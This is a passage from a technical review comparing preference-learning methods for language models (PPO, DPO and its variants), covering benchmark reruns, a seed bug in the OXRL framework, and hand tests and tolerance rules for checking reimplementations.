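Their PPO normalised advantages but kept small batches of 64 and a fixed reference model. It still had a small lead over DPO on general tasks, so that lead did not require the other two changes from Xu and colleagues, larger batches and an updated reference model.

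### Tülu 3 and a newer starting model

Later in 2024, the Tülu 3 team tried DPO and PPO on an early SFT checkpoint of their new model, again with UltraFeedback. They reused the UltraFeedback prompts for PPO and took its settings from Ivison and colleagues. The checkpoint averaged 55.7 on their benchmarks. DPO scored 55.2 with the one setting they tried, and PPO scored 54.5 and 55.5 with two different penalties.

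PPO's better run led DPO by 0.3 points, but neither method improved on the SFT model. UltraFeedback had raised Tülu 2's score by 4 to 5 points. The cause of this difference is uncertain because the benchmarks had also changed, but the data may have helped less because the newer model was already stronger. Only a length-normalised form of DPO beat the SFT model, scoring 57.3. That was the best of six settings, and the worst scored 46.8, so trying only two settings for PPO may well have been too few.

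Later in development, the team compared PPO and DPO again by training a reward model on one of their own DPO datasets and giving PPO the same prompts. PPO performed about as well as DPO, although the team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it. They chose length-normalised DPO for their preference data experiments because it was simpler and faster.

### When theory predicts a gap

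In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) ask when the two approaches should differ even when both are run perfectly. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that data are unlimited, and that training always finds the best available solution. They measure success by the true reward minus the drift penalty. Under these assumptions, any difference depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the language model can represent the ideal policy.

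| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the ideal policy | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| Language model cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

If the language model can't represent the ideal policy, RLHF with a correct reward model finds the policy it can represent that has the highest reward after the penalty. DPO finds the one that best predicts people's recorded choices, which may be a different policy. Fresh responses don't necessarily help, since Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has an advantage because it doesn't use one.

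Limited data add another difference. A reward model only has to judge a finished response. DPO has to build the same information into the probability of every token, including what each token implies for the rest of the response. A simple reward can therefore become a complicated target. In an example with two-token responses, Shi and colleagues let the reward for the first token depend on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, the errors in the learned reward are of the order

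$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k\log d}{n}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}.$$

In one cited measurement, 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features mattered. For $d = 4{,}096$, and ignoring constants, the reward model's error would be about 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than DPO's. The proof that DPO can't do better needs $n$ on the order of $d^2$, or about 17 million pairs, far more than the 60,908 in UltraFeedback. It also compares DPO with an idealised search for the relevant features. For a method that computers can run efficiently, the guaranteed error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is too slow to prove an advantage at that scale.

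Their experiments, though small, are more persuasive on this point than the bound. In tests of GPT-2-large with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, an ordinary reward model learned preferences better than DPO when data were scarce. When they froze some layers to create "weak" models, the better method changed as the theory predicts.

### What explains the reversal

The film-review task gives the clearest evidence that the PPO baselines of 2023 were weak. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win there to a poor reward model, a GPT-2-large trained for only three passes over the data. But DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true reward, which a poor reward model can't explain. In Shi and colleagues' theory, perfectly optimised PPO could not have lost that comparison, so PPO was probably poorly optimised. The unusable dialogue model also suggests that the baselines were weak. Even so, a strong PPO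 baseline might only have matched DPO on the 2023 tasks. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO led DPO by just 0.1 points on HH-RLHF, the source of the dialogue data.

The original baselines were arguably fair for most groups at the time. Rafailov and colleagues used publicly available PPO software, tuned it on one task, and claimed that DPO did as well or better with almost no tuning. For a team without RL specialists, that may have been the comparison that mattered. PPO's compute demands also support this view. In Ivison and colleagues' runs, generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time, before counting the reward model. This defence supports the claim that DPO was easier to use well, but not Rafailov and colleagues' stronger claim that DPO's trade-off between reward and drift "strictly dominates PPO". DPO wasn't easy for everyone either, since open-source developers needed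 months to find a learning rate that worked.

PPO may also have outperformed DPO in 2024 because it learns from responses generated during training, while DPO learns from a fixed dataset. Xu and colleagues tested an iterated version of DPO, in which the model generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and the model trains again. On HH-RLHF, this raised DPO's score from 0.611 to 0.678, closing about 63% of the gap to PPO. On SafeRLHF, iterated DPO matched PPO's safety rate but was still much less helpful. Training on new responses seems to explain much but not all of PPO's lead in dialogue.

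Iterated DPO did badly on code, solving 34.2% of the introductory APPS problems against 38.6% for the SFT model. This is a poor test of the fresh-data explanation, though, because when the model found no correct program for a problem, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. PPO training used programs the model wrote itself, each graded pass or fail.

### Where the comparison stands in 2026

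Shi and colleagues presented their analysis at ICML in 2026, but much of their evidence from larger models still comes from the 2023 and 2024 studies. They also cite two newer results. Razin and colleagues (2026) found that DPO learned rewards less well than a separate reward model in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Swamy and colleagues (2026) found that online DPO improved little on ordinary DPO with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. These results favour RLHF, but they do not establish a general ranking, and the theory gives good reasons not to expect one.

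PPO's 2024 margins over DPO are now mainly of historical interest. They come from Llama 2, Code Llama and an early Llama 3, and the Tülu 3 results show that a lead can shrink quickly on a newer starting model. Neither of the 2024 studies that favoured PPO included GRPO, which many later RL projects use instead. A current paper claiming an advantage over PPO therefore needs its own PPO run, with a tuned reward model and a search over the penalty.

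The most informative experiment would compare PPO and online DPO using the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses, with both tuned equally. Shi and colleagues came close with GPT-2-large, but none of the larger studies did this, so the contribution of PPO itself still can't be separated from that of fresh data.

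## Rerunning many methods in one codebase

Most comparisons of preference-learning methods come from people with a method to promote, or cover only two or three methods. A few teams have rerun many existing methods in one codebase, with the same data and tests, so their comparisons don't rely on copied scores or mix results from different libraries. The results still depend on how well the team tuned each method, how many random seeds it ran and whether its implementations match the originals.

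*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) tuned eight direct alignment algorithms on five models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) built a framework, OXRL, and used it to compare methods across model sizes and to compare 20 DPO-type losses at one size. An earlier Google Research benchmark, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), varied tasks, rewards and hyperparameters.

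| Study | Methods | Models | Hyperparameters | Runs and training seeds | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | 8 | Llama 3B and 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and 14B | At least six values of β, usually with four learning rates | One run per setting | Chat, summarisation, mathematics |
| Li, main comparison | 8 | Qwen 0.5B to 7B | One setting per method | One to three seeds | Mathematics, general knowledge |
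| Li, DPO variants | 20 | Qwen 1.5B | One setting per method | Five seeds | School mathematics |
| Spangher and colleagues | 17 | One size | Varied | About 3,500 runs | Several |

Gorbatovski and colleagues used their computing time for tuning, while Li used it for multiple seeds and model sizes. Spangher and colleagues had about 200 runs per algorithm if they divided them evenly, but Li points out that a benchmark at one model size can't detect rankings that change with size. A similar benchmark, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, followed up a 2024 paper that argued against using PPO for RLHF. It ran sixteen algorithms with extensive hyperparameter sweeps. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with its variants on several tasks but, according to Li, neither repeated runs with new seeds nor corrected for the number of comparisons.

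### Giving ORPO and ASFT an SFT stage and a β

ASFT is a one-stage method like ORPO. Neither needs a reference model, and both score a response by its log-odds:

$$r_{\mathrm{odds}}(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{1-\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, so a mean of 0.45 gives log-odds of −0.20. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log\pi(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{odds}}(y_w)-r_{\mathrm{odds}}(y_l)\big)$$

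$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}} = -\log\pi(y_w) - \lambda\big[\log\sigma(r_{\mathrm{odds}}(y_w))+\log\sigma(-r_{\mathrm{odds}}(y_l))\big]$$

The first term in each is the SFT loss on the preferred response, and $\lambda$ weights the preference part.

Gorbatovski and colleagues noticed that the preference parts of ASFT and ORPO already contain the SFT term. Applying $\sigma$ to the log-odds of a probability gives the probability back, so ASFT's bracket equals $\log\pi(y_w)+\log(1-\pi(y_l))$. ORPO's preference part contains the same two terms plus a third. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore tried dropping the explicit SFT term and running SFT as a separate stage first. They also multiplied the log-odds by a new parameter β, which gives the original preference part when β = 1.

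They tested the first change on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference training. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, in per cent:

| Training | ORPO, AlpacaEval 2 | ASFT, AlpacaEval 2 | ORPO, Arena-Hard | ASFT, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss, from the base model | 14.8 | 14.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Full loss, from the SFT model | 13.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
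| Preference part only, from the SFT model | 24.1 | 16.4 | 15.3 | 10.6 |

DPO scored 23.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.5 on Arena-Hard from the same SFT model. ORPO as published scored almost 9 points lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. As a two-stage method, ORPO matched DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 2 points lower on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues had reported that ORPO did better from an SFT checkpoint than from a base model, but in these runs that was true only without the SFT term.

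A bigger search can't explain the two-stage versions' improvement, because they were tuned over three learning rates and the one-stage versions over up to 24 combinations of settings. But one-stage ORPO did best at the highest learning rate and the highest $\lambda$ tried, so a wider search might have improved the published version.

The new β mattered even more for ASFT. In a later setup that used the larger UltraChat dataset for SFT, tuning β raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama summarised Reddit posts, ASFT's win rate against reference summaries rose from about 44% to 87%. A team that ran only the original loss would have greatly underestimated ASFT's performance on summarisation.

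Skipping SFT, which was the main attraction of one-stage methods, saves less than it seems to. Every method tested from the base model scored lower than it did after full SFT, and SFT on a tenth of UltraChat, about 20,800 examples, worked nearly as well as SFT on the whole dataset.

### Eight methods after tuning

For the main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues gave each method its own range of β, with at least six values, and usually tried four learning rates for each. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days. The best β for the 8-billion-parameter Llama ranged from 0.0003 to 1.0 across methods.

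They then grouped the methods by how the loss uses the two responses. A *pairwise* loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A *pointwise* loss has separate terms that push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise. ASFT is pointwise, and so are APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO, which use the same log-ratio to a reference model as DPO. The table gives win rates for Llama and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen, in per cent:

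| Method | Type | Llama 3B, summaries | Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
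| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

The four pairwise methods are within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2 with the larger Llama. SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points, and IPO is also ahead of DPO. The SimPO paper reported much larger gaps using the same datasets and a slightly older Llama of the same size, with SimPO 3.8 points above DPO and IPO at least 3 points below DPO.

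Tuning is a likely reason. DPO's best β was 0.003, lower than any value that Chen, Pan, Xiao or Liao and their colleagues listed in their searches. This fits Pan and colleagues' results in their Base setups, where DPO did best with the lowest β in their search range.

IPO did best at β = 0.001, where its target gap is 500. On a pair with a gap of 50, IPO still pushes at 90% of its starting strength, and DPO at β = 0.003 pushes at about 93%. The two losses therefore do nearly the same thing, and IPO's motivating feature, that it stops pushing at the target gap, has little effect. According to an earlier version of the paper, the gradients of the common reference-based losses point in the same direction as β approaches zero. The methods may score alike partly because tuning moved them to settings where their losses are nearly the same.

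The gap between the two groups is larger. With Llama 8B, the pairwise methods average 5.1 points more on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 more on Arena-Hard. ORPO beats ASFT by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, although both use the same log-odds score. DPO and ORPO are 1.4 points apart, despite using different scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that the type of ranking matters more than the score used.

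They used a permutation test on the difference between the groups. Eight methods can form two groups of four in 70 ways. If the actual grouping gives a larger gap than the other 69, the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can produce. With Llama 8B, the p-value was this low on all four measures, including one with Kimi K2.5 as the judge. With Llama 3B, the AlpacaEval 2 gap was only 0.5 points (p = 0.057).

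This test treats each method's best score as fixed and ignores variation between training runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues don't report repeating the chat-task training with different seeds, but the runs at neighbouring settings are a rough substitute. Averaged over each method's three best settings, the lowest pairwise score with Llama 8B is 25.7 and the highest pointwise score is 22.8, so one lucky run doesn't explain the gap. A lucky run may explain ORPO's first place, because ORPO drops from first to last among the pairwise methods on this average.

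The pairwise methods didn't get more tuning either. At this size, SimPO had one learning rate and seven values of β, DPO and IPO had 18 hyperparameter combinations each, and the pointwise methods had between 24 and 36. The limits of the search ranges are more of a concern, because APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest learning rate tried, and a lower one might have reduced their deficit.

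The claim that the score is secondary holds for the common scores but not for every score. In additional runs on Qwen, Gorbatovski and colleagues put two unusual scores into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. The pairwise loss did better each time, by 0.2 and 0.3 points at 7 billion parameters and by 2.4 and 0.9 at 14 billion. But with one of the scores, which came from a DPO variant based on a different divergence, even the pairwise version reached only 28.4 on Qwen 14B. That is 4.4 points below DPO and 2.4 below the weakest pointwise method in the table, so a bad score can lower results more than a pointwise loss does.

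### Why a pairwise loss might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues base their explanation on prompts whose responses all score high or all score low. Suppose a model scores the preferred response to one prompt at 3 and the rejected one at 1, and that β is 1. A DPO-type loss depends only on the difference of 2, and equals 0.13. If both scores fall by 2, to 1 and −1, the difference and the DPO-type loss stay the same. An ASFT-type loss falls from 1.36 to 0.63, although the model ranks the responses no better. Pointwise training therefore encourages the model to remove such shifts, and a model with limited capacity may rank responses less well as a result.

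Gorbatovski and colleagues built a toy version with random scores, a small neural network and an artificial shift added for half of the prompts, and ran each configuration 1,000 times. Without the shift, all the losses ranked equally well. With it, the pairwise losses did better in medium-sized networks, but there was little difference in very small or larger ones. The researchers see the same pattern in their language models. On this view, the 3-billion-parameter Llama was too weak on chat tasks to show a difference, the 8-billion-parameter one was in the middle range, and summarisation was easy for all methods.

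This account fits the results, but it can explain a null result by saying the task was either too hard or too easy. A stronger test would be to predict, before any preference training, whether the gap will appear for a given model and task. The researchers did measure how much of the variation in their trained models' scores was between prompts. This share was higher for the pairwise methods with Llama 8B, as the explanation requires, but the results with Llama 3B were mixed. All of this concerns fixed preference pairs, so it may not apply to online training.

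### Twenty DPO variants without a significant winner

Li instead tested every method in one setting. The base models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. The training data came from GSM8K, with preference pairs built from the model's own answers. The main test was accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The project took about 235 GPU-hours, which Li prices at roughly $705.

In the variant study, Li trained DPO and 19 alternatives on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with five seeds each, then compared each alternative with DPO. To allow for the 19 comparisons, Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by their number and lowers it to 0.0026. These are some of the results:

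| Method | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | < 0.0001 |

No alternative was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of about one point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

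The test was too weak to support this. Take two methods that both have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as DPO did. With five seeds each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$2.3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}}\approx 1.45 \text{ points.}$$

To be significant at the corrected threshold, a difference has to be about 4.3 times its standard error, or roughly 6 points. Many published improvements are smaller. AlphaPO scored 8 points below DPO and still was not significantly worse.

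Li states that the design had 80% power to detect a one-point effect, or an 80% chance of finding a true difference of that size. With five seeds per method and a standard deviation of 2.3, the true difference would have to be nearly 8 points to give that power. Detecting one point would take roughly 160 seeds per method.

The result for ORPO is better read as an estimate. Without correction for multiple comparisons, the 95% interval for its lead over DPO runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. A lead like this would sometimes appear by chance among 19 equally good methods, so it doesn't prove that ORPO is better, but it doesn't suggest that the two are equal either.

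Li's estimate of one point for the loss function also seems to predate a correction to the code. At this size, DPO, IPO and KTO were 1.2 points apart in the original runs and 3.2 points apart after the correction.

Li compares the finding with the history of generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained to fool a second network. According to Li, *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic et al., 2018) found that most GAN variants did not significantly outperform the original under controlled conditions, although hundreds of papers had claimed improvements. This precedent makes it more believable that many DPO variants add little, but it doesn't make up for a test that would miss a five-point gain.

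### The seed fault in OXRL

Repeating a run with another seed is useful only if the seed changes something. In OXRL, PyTorch's data sampler set the order of the training examples. The sampler uses seed 0 unless the calling program passes another, and OXRL did not pass one. Supervised and offline preference runs with different seeds therefore saw the same examples in the same order and mostly produced identical models. For example, DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

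Li discovered the fault after the original experiments, disclosed it and reran five methods at that size with working seeds:

| Method | Original score | Average of three working seeds | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 54.4 | 53.9–55.2 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.2 | 52.0–52.5 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 48.9–53.2 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.1 | 48.2–49.6 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 38.7 | 36.9–41.1 |

The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but the original scores for DPO and SimPO were higher than any from runs with working seeds. Three identical runs had therefore made a lucky result look precise. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs with working seeds scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

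It is unclear whether the fault also affected the 100 runs of the variant study. An appendix reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with byte-identical losses for all five seeds and attributes this to the sampler. If each of those 12 produced the same model five times, 48 of the 100 runs would be duplicates. Yet the same appendix reports a nonzero spread in accuracy for every variant, which identical models would not have produced, because the most likely token was always chosen in the test. The losses and accuracies may come from different batches of runs, but the paper doesn't resolve the conflict.

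### SimPO, last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion

Li claims that the ranking of methods reverses with model size. These are GSM8K accuracies in per cent. Li ran SGRPO, a version of GRPO, only on the two smallest models. The 7-billion-parameter runs trained adapters instead of all the weights.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
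| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO's hyperparameters probably put it at a disadvantage. The main comparison used γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a twentieth of the lowest β that Meng and colleagues recommend. With these values, the loss starts to level off only at a lead of about 5 in average log-probability per token, instead of about 0.5. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on Qwen2.5, the best β was 20 for both model sizes, 200 times Li's value.

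Li says each method in the variant study used its published default settings, but does not list them. SimPO scored 38.2% in that study and 38.7% in the main comparison, which suggests both studies used the same β. If so, the only significant result among the 19 comparisons was probably due to a badly chosen setting. SimPO still came first at 7 billion parameters with β = 0.1, so the setting can't have been equally harmful everywhere.

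The ranking at 7 billion parameters effectively rests on one run per method. Li did not rerun these experiments after correcting the seeds, and SFT, DPO and SimPO each scored exactly the same in every repeated run. SimPO leads DPO by about 2 points, or 26 test problems, but if the two scores were independent, the margin of error from the choice of problems alone would be 2.7 points.

The lead also depends on how the program marks the answers. The scores above come from strict marking, which requires the answer in a set format. Li also reports a lenient version that accepts other formats:

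| Method, 7B | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under lenient marking, SimPO falls from first to fourth and DPO leads it by 4.0 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found DPO 4.0 points ahead of SimPO on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, though they used the base version and different preference pairs. Li interprets SimPO's higher score under strict marking as a sign of unusually good formatting. But a lenient program should normally find at least as many correct answers as a strict one. SimPO's model may instead have kept writing after its answer, causing the lenient program to pick up a later number.

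Formatting affects the 3-billion-parameter results even more. The untrained model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under lenient marking. Training lowered the lenient score to 44.3% for SFT, 42.9% for DPO and 40.6% for SimPO. Li uses this model to argue that adapters did not cause the reversal, since all three methods scored about the same with adapters as with full training. That comparison mainly shows that adapters didn't change formatting at 3 billion parameters. Nobody ran full training at 7 billion, so the effects of model size and adapters can't be separated in the headline result.

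Li ranks model size first among design choices, at about 50 points. Most of this comes from differences between the starting models. With adapter training, DPO's score rises by about 68 points from the 3- to the 7-billion-parameter model, but the score before training already rises by 65.

The rankings on other tests carry little information. On MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems, the five methods that Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so SimPO's rise from last to second on MATH could easily be chance. It is clearer that training on GSM8K hardly changed general ability. On three tests of science knowledge and common sense, all the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged within 0.3 points of the untrained one.

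### Every method in these studies is a reimplementation

A single codebase makes differences between two methods easier to interpret, but someone still has to implement each method in it. The studies therefore have the same problems as rebuilt baselines, but for 8 or 20 methods instead of one. A researcher who adds 20 losses also has less time to check each one than a team that rebuilds a single baseline.

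Li's results contain several warning signs. The SPPO loss climbed to 84 and Cal-DPO's ended between 10 and 45, although both models scored above DPO. The smallest model trained with CISPO, a GRPO variant, solved 0.15% of the problems, and its training produced invalid numbers. Li takes this failure as evidence about how the algorithm assigns credit to tokens, but a wrong setting or a programming error could produce the same results.

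A method's name doesn't guarantee that the code implements that method either. Li describes RDPO as adding a "robust divergence penalty", while the R-DPO in the SimPO paper adds a length penalty. So Li's low score for RDPO may not be evidence of how well R-DPO performs.

OXRL is also designed so that contributors add an algorithm by writing only its loss function. This keeps the rest of the training setup equal, but much of what defines some methods lies outside the loss function. SPPO, for example, relies on new responses from the model being trained. The variant runs took at most 27 minutes on one GPU, while SGRPO, which does generate responses, took about 84 minutes on two. The variants therefore probably trained on fixed pairs throughout, in which case the SPPO row shows results for its loss function without self-play.

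Gorbatovski and colleagues did the opposite with ORPO and ASFT, deliberately changing and improving both. Their scores show what the two formulas can do in a common pipeline, but not what a user gets from following the ORPO paper, so anyone who copies the ORPO score into a table should say which version it belongs to.

Faults in shared code are another common risk. A fault that affects only length-normalised losses, for example, would affect SimPO, ORPO and ASFT but not DPO. The most useful check is therefore whether codebases written by different people give similar results. These results can differ widely. AlphaPO, which rewards a transformed average token probability, scored 8.1 points below DPO in Li's runs with 1.5 billion parameters, but 0.7 points below on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen after Gorbatovski and colleagues had tried more than 70 combinations of AlphaPO's settings.

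## Checking a reimplementation before it serves as a baseline

A wrong loss, a bug in the training library or a badly chosen β can each make a baseline score too low, and the final score doesn't show which one is responsible. Researchers who rebuild a method can narrow down the cause by testing the loss by hand, recovering a known special case, reproducing a published result, repeating the run in a second library, asking the original authors, and publishing their code and logs. The first two checks take minutes and need no training.

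### Testing the loss without training anything

The hand test compares the code's output with a value worked out on paper. Take one preference pair with these log-probabilities per token, where the last token of each response is the end-of-text token:

| Response | Model in training | Reference model | Summed log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −1.0, −0.5, −0.2 | −1.5, −0.8, −0.4 | +1.0 |
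| Rejected | −1.4, −0.5 | −1.0, −0.3 | −0.6 |

The gap $h$ is 1.6, so at β = 0.5 the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0.8)$, or 0.371. Several common mistakes give a different value:

| What the code does | Loss |
|---|---|
| Follows the formula | 0.371 |
| Masks the end-of-text tokens | 0.437 |
| Averages over tokens instead of summing | 0.547 |
| Leaves out the reference model | 0.644 |
| Swaps the two responses | 1.171 |

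The test responses need more than one token each, because the sum and average of the token log-probabilities are equal for a one-token response. The same pair would expose an IPO loss that sums log-probabilities where it should average them, an error Hugging Face corrected in TRL.

The test should run its numbers through the real masking code, for example by using a dummy model that returns fixed probabilities. Typing the totals straight into the loss function tests only that function's last line. Even when the test includes the masking code, an error that counts prompt tokens shows up only if the loss is length-normalised.

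A reimplementation can also be tested on special cases, where the right answer is known in advance. At the first step of DPO, the model and its reference model are normally identical, so the loss should be $\log 2$, or 0.693, for every pair and every β. IPO with τ = 0.1 should start at 25. A different value points to active dropout, the wrong reference checkpoint, or text formatted differently for the two models. For PPO, Huang and colleagues note that the ratio of new to old probabilities should start at 1. Checking the starting loss can't replace the hand test, because the DPO loss still starts at 0.693 if the code averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, swaps the chosen and rejected responses, or uses the wrong β.

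Newer methods often contain an older one as a special case. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, propose HyPO, which changes DPO only on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\})\big)$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one in the trained model, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference in the reference model. DPO uses $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ where HyPO uses the maximum. HyPO code should therefore match trusted DPO code exactly when $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is zero or more, and give the pair more weight than DPO when it is negative. With β = 1, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=-3$ and $\Delta_\theta=-1$, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12 and HyPO should give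 it 0.73.

### Reproducing a published result first

The next step is to run the rebuilt method with the original paper's model, data, settings and evaluation, and to change nothing until the score matches. This exposes errors outside the loss, such as a wrong learning rate, chat template or decoding setting. It also takes far more compute than a hand test, so the choice of target matters. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026), a benchmark of AI agents that reproduce papers, uses the cheapest configuration in each paper that still establishes its central claim. Intermediate scores are useful targets too, since there is no point in starting PPO if the SFT model or the reward model misses its published score.

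The target score also has to come from the same version of the method as the reimplementation. Yuan and colleagues describe HyPO as a one-line change to DPO, but their main results also use a reference model already trained with SimPO and an extra margin of 10. With Llama-3-Base, the full method reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 29.3% without the stronger reference model and 24.3% for DPO. A researcher who implemented only the one-line change and aimed for 34.7% could mistake the shortfall for a bug and spend weeks looking for it.

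Their baselines show how far a careful reproduction can drift. Yuan and colleagues closely followed the setups of Meng and colleagues and used some of their released models. These are the length-controlled win rates from both papers, in per cent:

| Setup | DPO, reported by Meng | DPO, reproduced by Yuan | SimPO, reported by Meng | SimPO, reproduced by Yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 22.6 | 21.5 | 27.3 |
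| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 35.1 | 32.1 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 24.3 | 22.0 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 40.9 | 44.7 | 46.0 |

In three of the four setups, the reproduced scores are 6 to 9 points higher. SimPO's lead over DPO changes less, by at most 2.6 points. High baseline scores don't exaggerate HyPO's advantage, so they are less worrying than low ones would be. They still mean that something in the pipeline differs, and a researcher who expected 22.0 and got 30.7 should find out what. The only evaluation change Yuan and colleagues mention is a newer version of the software that generates the answers.

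### Deciding whether the scores match

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) mostly judged his 255 reproduction attempts by whether a paper's claims and rankings held up. As a last resort, he accepted a score within 10% of the reported one. For a reported score of 22.0, that allows a difference of 2.2 points, which is more than many preference-learning papers claim as an improvement. Researchers should set the tolerance for a baseline before seeing any scores, and it should be smaller than the improvement they hope to show.

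Suppose the paper reports 22.0 and a difference of 2 points is tolerable. The reproduction then matches if its true average lies between 20.0 and 24.0. With $n$ seeds, a mean score $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation $s$, the 90% interval for the true average is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's distribution and is 2.92 for three seeds and 1.83 for ten. A 90% interval leaves a 5% risk on each side, one for a true average that is too low and one for an average that is too high.

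| Seeds | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Entirely between 20.0 and 24.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.8 | 0.9 | 19.3 to 22.3 | No |
| 10 | 20.8 | 0.9 | 20.3 to 21.3 | Yes |

Three seeds aren't enough to establish a match, because the true average could be as low as 19.3. With the same mean and spread, ten seeds are enough, and six would have been just enough.

An ordinary significance test would lead to the opposite conclusion, because it makes a reproduction more likely to pass when it is run with fewer seeds. With three seeds, the interval includes 22.0, so the reproduction is "not significantly different" from the paper, which a hasty reader would call a match. With ten seeds, the interval excludes 22.0, so the reproduction is significantly worse than reported, but by a tolerable amount.

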